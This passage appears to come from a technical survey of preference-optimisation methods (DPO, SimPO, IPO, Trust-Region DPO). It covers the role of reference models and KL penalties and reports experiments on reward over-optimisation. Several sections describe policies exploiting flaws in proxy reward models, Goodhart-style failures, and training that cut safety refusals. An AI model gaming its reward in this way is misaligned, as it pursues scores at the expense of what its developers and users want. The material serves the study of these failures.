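P is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so this loss also normalises for length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the main models. As in DPO, the push to separate the two answers weakens as the preferred answer's odds rise relative to the other's. The push is scaled by 0.5 when the odds are equal and by 0.25 when the preferred answer's odds are three times the other's.

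The first term, which rewards imitation of the preferred answer, replaces the anchor. A loss that only compares two answers can fall while both become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability drops faster. The imitation term penalises any drop in the preferred answer's probability. But it also pushes the model to copy the data, which can limit what the model learns from the comparison. When Meng and colleagues added an imitation term to SimPO on a Llama 3 model, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4, although its mathematics score improved.

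### An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty

Deleting the reference from the loss also changes the objective that the loss stands for. Liu and colleagues identified the new objective by repeating the derivation of DPO with entropy in place of the KL penalty. The entropy of a policy is H(π) = −E[ log π(y|x) ], which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The objective becomes

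maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + β · H(π)

By the same steps as before, the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is now the sum of exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log π_opt(y|x) + β log Z(x). The Z terms again cancel between two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model yields

loss = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) )

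This is the DPO loss without its reference terms. Using the policy's own log-probability as the reward amounts to training with an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, use this result to connect SimPO with the same objective. They stress that SimPO's length normalisation and target margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation.

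An entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution over possible answers. If there are N possible answers up to some maximum length, the uniform distribution u gives each one probability 1/N, and KL(π ‖ u) = log N − H(π). Raising the entropy is therefore the same as moving the policy π closer to u. Nearly all of the N answers are gibberish, and most are close to the maximum length, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000 times as many strings of 101 tokens as of 100. A penalty with this reference can keep a policy's answers varied, but it does not favour fluent or brief answers.

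### Comparisons with a well-tuned DPO

Liu and colleagues tested the bare loss, with no length normalisation, target margin or imitation term. They trained the same Mistral model on UltraFeedback with three losses, each at its best β. The third loss keeps a reference but leaves out the prompt, using the probability that the SFT model assigns to the answer alone.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 score | Ranking accuracy | Average length | Best β |
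|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 | 0.01 |
| Policy's own probability only | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 | 100 |
| Reference that ignores the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 | 0.01 |

Without a reference, the model ranked the most pairs correctly, but its answers were worse than the DPO model's and about twice as long. Even a reference that ignored the prompt kept the length near that of DPO. The cause appears to be the end-of-sequence token. Training without a reference gave this token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but distinguished less between the ends of good and bad answers.

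The best β for the bare loss was 100. At that value, the weight on a pair falls to 0.1 once the policy margin reaches 0.022 nats, so training has little further effect on a pair almost as soon as the policy ranks the two answers correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bare loss needs the extra entropy to prevent degeneration.

Tuning β can also reverse published rankings. Zephyr, a Mistral model that its developers trained by DPO with β at 0.1, scored 13.42 on the same benchmark. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, but DPO reached 16.25 when β was lowered to 0.01. The original evidence for ORPO had a similar weakness, because Hong and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter models mainly with models that other teams had trained on other data. When they trained Llama 2 with DPO themselves, it produced outputs that they could not evaluate, which suggests a problem with that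 baseline.

SimPO's advantage is harder to attribute to poor tuning, because Meng and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO and searched for the best learning rate for each method. In the "base" settings below, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and used the standard UltraFeedback pairs. In the "instruct" settings, they started from a released assistant and built new pairs from its answers. The scores are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 percentages.

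| Setting | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3, base | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3, instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

A Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes.

It is less clear that removing the reference is why SimPO wins. Meng and colleagues also tried DPO with length normalisation. On the Mistral base model this scored 21.0, almost level with SimPO's 21.5, so normalisation accounts for nearly all of the gain there. On the Mistral instruct model it scored only 21.7, worse than ordinary DPO. They attribute the difference to the training pairs, because the standard pairs have a strong length bias, while the two answers in the model's own pairs are about equally long. When they relabelled the Llama 3 instruct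 pairs with a better reward model, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO led only after correction for length, by 53.7% to 48.2%, because its answers were shorter.

These results fit together if the reference and length normalisation partly serve the same purpose. The bare loss lacks both and does worse than DPO. Adding normalisation makes a reference-free loss at least competitive for chat. The policy then stays near its starting point mostly because of the training schedule. Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's reasonably low divergence from the SFT model to a small learning rate and varied data, and they warn that the method could in principle reach a low loss while the text degenerates. On Llama 3, raising the learning rate from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ improved the chat score from 38.8 to 53.7 but damaged general knowledge and mathematics.

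### Why entropy fails when the policy writes its own data

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether its underlying objective also works in online training, where the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and added either a KL penalty or a length-normalised entropy bonus to the reward. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

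At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, the entropy bonus led to over-optimisation at every model size. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model improved on its SFT model, but it did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero, so the improvement came from the low learning rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT model with any of the six entropy weights, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

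A possible reason is that the entropy bonus has no reference term. For each sampled answer, the KL penalty adds −β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x) to the reward. The entropy bonus adds only the first term (divided by length in these experiments), which raises the reward for answers to which the policy assigns low probability. Without the second term, the reward isn't reduced for text that is also improbable under a sound language model. As the policy drifts from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus can reward further drift.

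A test of this reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalised entropy. That prevented over-optimisation in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where limiting the size of each policy update also failed. Each configuration ran only once, on one task, and the middle-sized model was, oddly, the least stable. The contrast with the KL penalty is still large enough to justify advising against relying on entropy alone in online training.

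They argue that SimPO works well offline because the fixed answers limit where the policy can go and the target margin γ stands in for the reference margin. In a DPO run on the smallest Pythia model, reference margins stayed within a narrow range, much like a constant γ. However, the plot shows batch averages, which would hide large differences between individual pairs.

### A stronger reference

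If the reference limits what DPO can achieve, a better reference might raise that limit. Liu and colleagues tried replacing the SFT model with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.40. The table gives the best score over the values of β they tried.

| Reference | Training Mistral | Training Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
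| Own SFT model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The Mistral model gained four points from a reference built on the same pretrained model. With that reference, Tulu 2's best score was below its score before training, and its output degenerated at β = 0.1 or less. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, by far the strongest of the three references, raised Tulu 2's score by less than a point, and Mistral scored slightly lower with it than with its own SFT model as the reference.

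Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference has to be compatible with the model being trained, probably through a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. Tulu 2 comes from Llama 2, which would explain why it did better with a Llama reference. Tulu 2 and the Llama reference split text into tokens differently, so compatibility does not require a common vocabulary. But the researchers tested only two trained models and two new references, which is little evidence for a general rule, and they had no measure of similarity that could predict which combinations would work.

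The formula for the optimum explains why the best β rose to 1 in both successful cases. The optimal policy is the reference reweighted by the reward, so a large β now keeps the policy close to a better model than its own starting point. The method therefore partly copies the reference. Mistral scored 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, and anyone able to use that reference could have deployed it instead.

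### A reference trained on the same pairs

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, do without an outside model. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO. They then start again from the original SFT model and train it on the same pairs with DPO, using the model from the first run as the frozen reference.

In ordinary DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, but the new reference changes the weights from the first step. Suppose β is 0.1 and the SFT model has a margin of 0 on two pairs, while the first run produced margins of +20 and −5. The starting weights are then σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned and less to those that conflicted with the rest of the data.

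The second run added an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard across base and instruct versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pan and colleagues tuned every method, so weak baselines are unlikely to explain the gain. Liu and colleagues had already tried almost the same procedure on their Mistral model, with a smaller benefit. Their first DPO run scored 16.24. The second scored 16.75 at β = 1 but did worse than the first at the four other values of β.

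Pre-DPO needs two training runs, and it weakens the reference as an independent check on the data. A reference trained on the preference pairs also learns any flaws in them, and the second run then keeps the policy close to that reference. The reference also still favours the rejected answer on many pairs, as Yuan and colleagues found with their SimPO-trained reference.

### A reference that follows the policy

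Trust-Region DPO updates the reference during a single run. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, propose two versions. A hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. A soft update mixes them in at every step:

new reference weights = α · policy weights + (1 − α) · old reference weights

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the problem as a stale reference, where the policy moves further from the original model as it improves until the penalty blocks further progress. A hard update removes that distance and returns the weight on every pair to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues give another reason for updating, which is that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair and shifts it to text outside the data. They suspect that once the weights have faded, the loss is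 too flat for training to reverse this, and that updating the reference restores the curvature. In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the data, and both kinds of update reduced the shift.

On a Llama 3 base model, Trust-Region DPO scored 27.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates, against 18.2 for DPO. The gain was smaller on the instruct version, where the scores were 43.5 and 42.8 against 40.3. The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues, whose set-up the team copied, so SimPO's scores are also comparable. Trust-Region DPO was well ahead of SimPO on the base model (22.0 for SimPO) and slightly behind on the instruct model (44.7 for SimPO). With Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation, Trust-Region DPO beat DPO in eight of twelve comparisons judged by GPT-4 and lost the other four.

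The price is that the reference no longer limits total drift. Suppose each stage of training reaches its optimum before the reference moves. The first stage multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. The second stage starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

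which is the optimum for a fixed reference with β/k in place of β. In the earlier two-answer example, one stage at β = 1 raised the better answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.40. A second stage raises it to 0.65, exactly what a fixed reference gives at β = 0.5. With an update every 32 steps, as in the Llama 3 experiments, a run of 500 steps would replace the reference 15 times, so the stated β says little about how far the policy can move from the SFT model.

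In practice, training stages end well short of their optimum, and a moving reference was not equivalent to a smaller β. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models at several values of β and had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, policies trained with a moving reference received higher ratings than those trained with ordinary DPO. Their best ratings were also higher, and came at a greater divergence. This supports the view that distance from the SFT model is not harmful in itself.

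Pan and colleagues object that frequent updates make the weights on different pairs more alike, and the settings support this. With α = 0.8 at every step, the reference is on average only a quarter of a step behind the policy, so every weight stays close to 0.5. This is nearly the constant weighting that made an early baseline in *Direct Preference Optimization* repeat a single word. The Llama 3 models did not collapse, but little in such a loss would stop them from drifting, so any limit on drift would come mainly from the learning rate and the length of the run.

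### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

The same method can extend a reinforcement learning run. When the KL penalty has grown enough to cancel any further gain in reward, replacing the reference with the current policy resets the penalty to zero, so training can raise the reward again. If the reward stays the same, each completed stage multiplies the odds of a given answer by the same factor. A fault in the reward model that multiplies a bad answer's odds by 2.7 in one stage therefore multiplies them by about 22,000 after ten.

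Staying close to a recent copy of the policy is a poor substitute for staying close to the original. When Çağatan and Akgün relaxed the KL penalty, the divergence between successive policies remained bounded even in runs that eventually over-optimised. And if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model when the reference is reset, the new reference contains the exploit, and the penalty makes it harder to train away.

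New judgements reduce this risk. Meng and colleagues describe iterative forms of preference training that replace the reference with the latest policy or collect new pairs in each round. Labels on new pairs sampled from the current policy can correct errors from earlier rounds, but resetting the reference under an unchanged reward model only reinforces the same errors. In either case, the original SFT model is worth keeping, because divergence from the latest reference no longer measures how far the policy has moved in total.

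## When the penalty fails to prevent over-optimisation

A KL penalty penalises every departure from the reference policy, whether it improves the answers or exploits a fault in the reward. Over-optimisation begins when raising the learned reward further makes the answers worse. To find that point, researchers have to score many versions of a policy on both the learned reward and the quality it is meant to measure.

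### Proxy and gold rewards

Measuring over-optimisation with human ratings is too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

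They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but it still moves the distribution of answers, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. With n at 1,000 this is 5.9 nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

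best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Each method has its own constants a and b, and a larger b means an earlier peak. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't describe the very start of training.

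Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from a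 recent version of the policy. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

In this experiment, the penalty's usefulness depended on where training stopped. Someone with a gold score can stop when it peaks, but ordinary training has no gold score.

Random error in the proxy would not produce such a peak. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers selected for a proxy score 2 points above average will then be 1 point above average on the gold score, on average. The proxy overestimates the gain, but more selection still raises the gold score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For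 example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

### The same pattern in DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this problem also affects DPO, which has no separate reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO (described below) and SLiC, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

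With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference increased. When the penalty was weak, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is much stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

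The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference at a given β and over-optimised almost at once. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. A length penalty changed the tradeoff between win rate and divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

The usual training statistics were poor indicators of over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had almost no relation to the win rate, and the training loss was no better a predictor. Anyone relying on these statistics could keep training well after the win rate had peaked.

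### How much divergence the data can support

More preference data should make a larger divergence safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much larger. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons. A share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. If the policy may move K nats from the reference, its average gain in true quality is at most

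σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM can be expected to suit the prompt. The most a policy can do with the data is pick the best answer they describe, and the best of N normal draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log N). With 600 relevant answers, a KL budget beyond about 6.4 nats brings no further gain in this model. Ten times as much data raises that limit to only 8.7 nats and increases the largest possible gain by only 17%.

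To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. A curve that grows with the square root of the log of the number of comparisons explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and fitted much better than linear or square-root growth. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar answers outside the data, which is too pessimistic for real reward models. Its practical advice, that a tenfold increase in data justifies only a slightly weaker anchor, is still plausible.

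### Answers that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on the margins between the answers in the data. Unlike the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, it includes no average over the policy's own answers, so any change to the policy that preserves those margins leaves the loss the same.

A policy can minimise the DPO loss and still be far from the reference, as a variation on an example from Rafailov and colleagues shows. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference gives A and B a probability of almost one half each and gives C, which is gibberish, one in a billion. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, one in favour of each. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, as they are under the reference, so it is just as low for a policy that gives A and B 0.5% each and C the remaining 99%. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 20 nats, so the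 explicit penalty would rule it out at any ordinary β.

Training changes weights that all answers share, so it can shift probability to unseen answers such as C, even though nothing in the loss specifically favours C. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With each of the three losses, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

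### Pairs with only one label

DPO's anchor can also fail on the answers it does measure. Chen and colleagues showed that, at the optimum, the odds of one answer over another are the reference odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of people who prefer the first answer and β is the strength of the anchor. If everyone prefers the first answer, α is 1 and the factor is infinite for every β, so the optimal policy never gives the other answer.

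Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples often produce unanimous labels. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. Many data sets have only one label per pair, so every pair is unanimous. The loss on such a pair, −log σ( β(m − m_ref) ), keeps falling as the policy margin m grows and never reaches a minimum. A larger β makes the gradient fade sooner, but the margin keeps growing until training ends.

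RLHF is less prone to this kind of over-optimisation because its reward model doesn't fit the labels perfectly, and developers often regularise it as well. The model therefore never assigns the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply, and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which removes the infinity from the objective. The reward for an answer is its probability of beating an answer drawn from the data. This probability is at most 1, so the KL penalty always affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference and the data both give two answers equally often, and people always prefer the first. Against a random answer from the data, the first wins three quarters of the time, counting a comparison with itself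 as half a win, and the second wins one quarter. The optimal policy gives the first answer with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. Under DPO the probability is 1 at all three values of β.

For training on stored pairs, this objective leads to the loss

loss = ( m − m_ref − 1/(2β) )²

The IPO loss is lowest when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by a fixed amount, which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. Any further growth increases the loss. In small artificial problems with three or four answers, DPO produced extreme policies at every β that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large.

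Those problems are far simpler than language, but IPO also over-optimised less than DPO in the summarisation experiments, and it ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. Part of that difference may come from how the two losses scale with β. The version of IPO that Rafailov and colleagues used has a target margin of 1/β, where DPO still increases the margin with a gradient weight of 0.27. The same β therefore keeps IPO closer to the reference policy.

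IPO does not constrain answers outside the data. Its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the margin between the compared answers, so it would also accept the gibberish in the three-answer example. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) offers some practical evidence. It reports that scores on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data fell with both DPO and IPO, but not with a loss that includes an explicit reference term.

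### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the margin grows but the preferred answer becomes less probable, which it calls likelihood displacement. The first experiment used DPO to train a model on a single prompt with two one-word answers. When a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

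The explanation lies in how a model scores words. It represents each word by a list of numbers and scores it by the inner product of that list with the model's internal state. Suppose each list has two numbers, for disagreement and emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Training that favours "No" over "Never" pushes the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.2, −1). Each word's score changes in proportion to its inner product with this direction, which is −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both. A full update also changes the words' own representations, which raises the score of "No", so the outcome depends on the relative size of the two effects.

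The more alike the two answers are, the more their shared features cancel out of the update. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They add up the states along each answer, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. In tests on subsets of UltraFeedback, pairs with higher scores always produced a larger fall in the preferred answers' probability. An earlier proposed measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, predicted almost none of this fall.

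Displacement made two chat models refuse far fewer unsafe requests when the researchers tried to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so on more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and a general reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The researchers trained the models only to refuse, so a tradeoff with helpfulness can't explain the result.

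An exact KL penalty would not necessarily have prevented this either. On a prompt that the reference refuses 74.4% of the time, a policy can cut refusals to 33.4% with a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats, if it keeps the reference's relative frequencies within refusals and within harmful answers. The divergence is small because the reference already complied fairly often, so a change that matters a lot for safety can require little KL divergence.

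The preferred answers can become less likely without the policy getting worse. When the reference has learned to imitate the preferred answers, they are roughly samples from it, so their average probability has to fall as the policy moves away. In the summarisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and dropped only later. Whether the fall is harmful depends on which answers gain the probability, and in general chat these are often just as good.

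### Coverage and a stronger penalty

Several theoretical papers ask whether a different penalty would do better. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence measures the wrong thing. What a trainer needs to know is how reliable the learned reward is on the answers the policy now gives, and this depends on how well the data cover those answers. They measure coverage by

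C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where the average is over the policy's own answers, and a larger C means worse coverage. Suppose the policy always gives one answer, to which the reference assigns probability q. If the answers in the data came from the reference, this answer makes up a share q of them, so judging it well takes about 1/q times as much data as judging an answer the reference always gives. C is exactly 1/q, whereas the KL divergence is log(1/q). When q drops from one in a thousand to one in a billion, C grows a millionfold and the KL divergence merely triples.

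Their remedy, chi-squared preference optimisation, keeps the KL penalty and adds one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to C up to a constant. In practice, this changes one line of DPO, replacing log z in the loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The method also clips very large differences between the two answers. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. With the chi-squared term, the limit is of the order of 11 times.

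Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of any comparison policy's true reward by an amount proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of preference pairs and C measures coverage of the comparison policy, with higher values meaning worse coverage. Poor coverage of other policies does not weaken this guarantee. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee, because the amount of data it needs grows as coverage worsens for the worst-covered policy the model could represent. They also construct a case in which DPO either over-optimises or stays too close to the reference, whatever the value of β.

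The guarantee requires strong assumptions: the reference policy generated the answers in the data, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards, and the network can represent the optimal policy. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. The researchers prove that no method can achieve such a guarantee for preferences that don't follow any reward function.

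They also assume that the implicit rewards stay within a fixed range, and the three-answer example shows why the new term matters for this assumption. The policy in that example made gibberish about a billion times as likely as it was under the reference. At β = 0.1, DPO's implicit reward for the gibberish is only 2.1, which is unremarkable. With z + log z, the reward is about 100 million, far outside any sensible range. But the loss still evaluates only the answers in the data, so real training has to enforce the range in some other way. The new loss should also do little against likelihood displacement, because when an answer becomes less likely than under the reference, z is below 1 and log z soon dominates.

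*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to the KL penalty. It proves that a trainer can learn efficiently from the estimated reward without adjusting it for uncertainty, using data that cover only one good policy. This is possible because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the probability that any candidate optimal policy assigns to a response within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's.

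The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues measure the true reward minus the KL penalty, whereas Huang and colleagues measure the true reward alone. With a strong anchor, a policy can be nearly optimal by the first measure while its true reward is far below what is possible. The bound that Wu and colleagues prove for online training also contains the factor exp(1/β), so it is most useful when the anchor is strong.

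### Rare large errors and uncertain imitators

How badly a KL penalty can fail also depends on the size of the rarest errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference.

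Suppose one in a trillion of the reference policy's answers has a reward that is too high by a million. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains 1,000 points of average reward without being any better. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 nats, because 99.9% of its answers are the same as before, and the penalty is therefore small. If the reward errors instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of nearly 1,000 nats.

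If reward errors are light-tailed, then in theory weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy become as useful as one likes. Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails. They caution that heavy-tailed quantities are common and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Light tails alone don't guarantee improvement, though. If the highest scores systematically go to bad answers, optimisation will find those answers even when every error is small. Gao and colleagues measured falling gold scores, which suggest systematic errors of this kind.

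Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that the reference itself can be a weakness. A pretrained or SFT model imitates people, and in an unfamiliar situation a good imitator should be unsure what they would do. Suppose it gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that a person would behave in a particular harmful way. A policy that always behaves that way then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the answer is. The less the imitator knows, the more kinds of behaviour incur only a small penalty. Their proof concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator and a very capable optimiser, and they say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the failure in its exact form. As a theoretical alternative, they suggest an imitator that gives an action a high probability only if all its leading hypotheses do.

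### Remedies

The easiest precaution is to stop training before quality declines. The loss and the ranking accuracy are poor guides to quality, so people or a separate model need to judge answers sampled during training. A second precaution is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised similarity scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Discarding at least 85% of a data set is a lot to lose, and the experiment covers only refusals. Training on the benchmark's own answers, which came from a varied set of models and had human labels, also avoided the problem.

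Another common remedy adds a likelihood term, −log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. ORPO uses this imitation term in place of a reference. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further. In the three-answer example it would exclude the gibberish, since A and B can't both become rare without a large loss.

Theoretical support for the likelihood term is more qualified. Earlier work had proved that a version of the term, computed on samples from the reference, protects against over-optimisation. Those proofs assume that if a network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks don't have this property, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it. Part of the reason is that a policy can keep good answers likely and still give a small share of its probability to very bad ones. If that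 share is 1%, the log-probability of each other answer falls by only 0.01 nats.

A more direct repair is to restore the average over the policy's own answers, which DPO leaves out. Raheja and Pochhi describe hybrid preference optimisation, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from answers the policy writes during training. This requires generating text but no new labels. The added penalty would apply to the gibberish as soon as the policy began to produce it. But changes that barely increase the KL divergence, such as the loss of refusals, could still occur.

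New labels on the policy's own answers go further, and Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain in gold score becomes

d · (a − b · log d + b · log k)

The extra term, b · d · log k, moves the peak to k times the distance and multiplies the largest possible gain by k. This assumes that every round goes as well as the first and that the distances add together. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. New labels also leave the term with a unchanged, so ordinary noise in the reward still wastes some of the optimisation in each round. New labels cannot correct mistakes that the labellers keep making either, and this experiment could not measure the effect of such mistakes because the gold model was right by definition.

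## What wrong preference labels do, and whether the reference protects against them

Every preference data set contains some labels that mark the worse answer as preferred. Errors spread evenly across all pairs partly cancel out in training, but errors that favour a particular kind of answer add up. In practice, the reference policy protects only weakly against either kind, because its own ranking of the two answers conflicts with correct labels about as often as with wrong ones.

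### How labels go wrong

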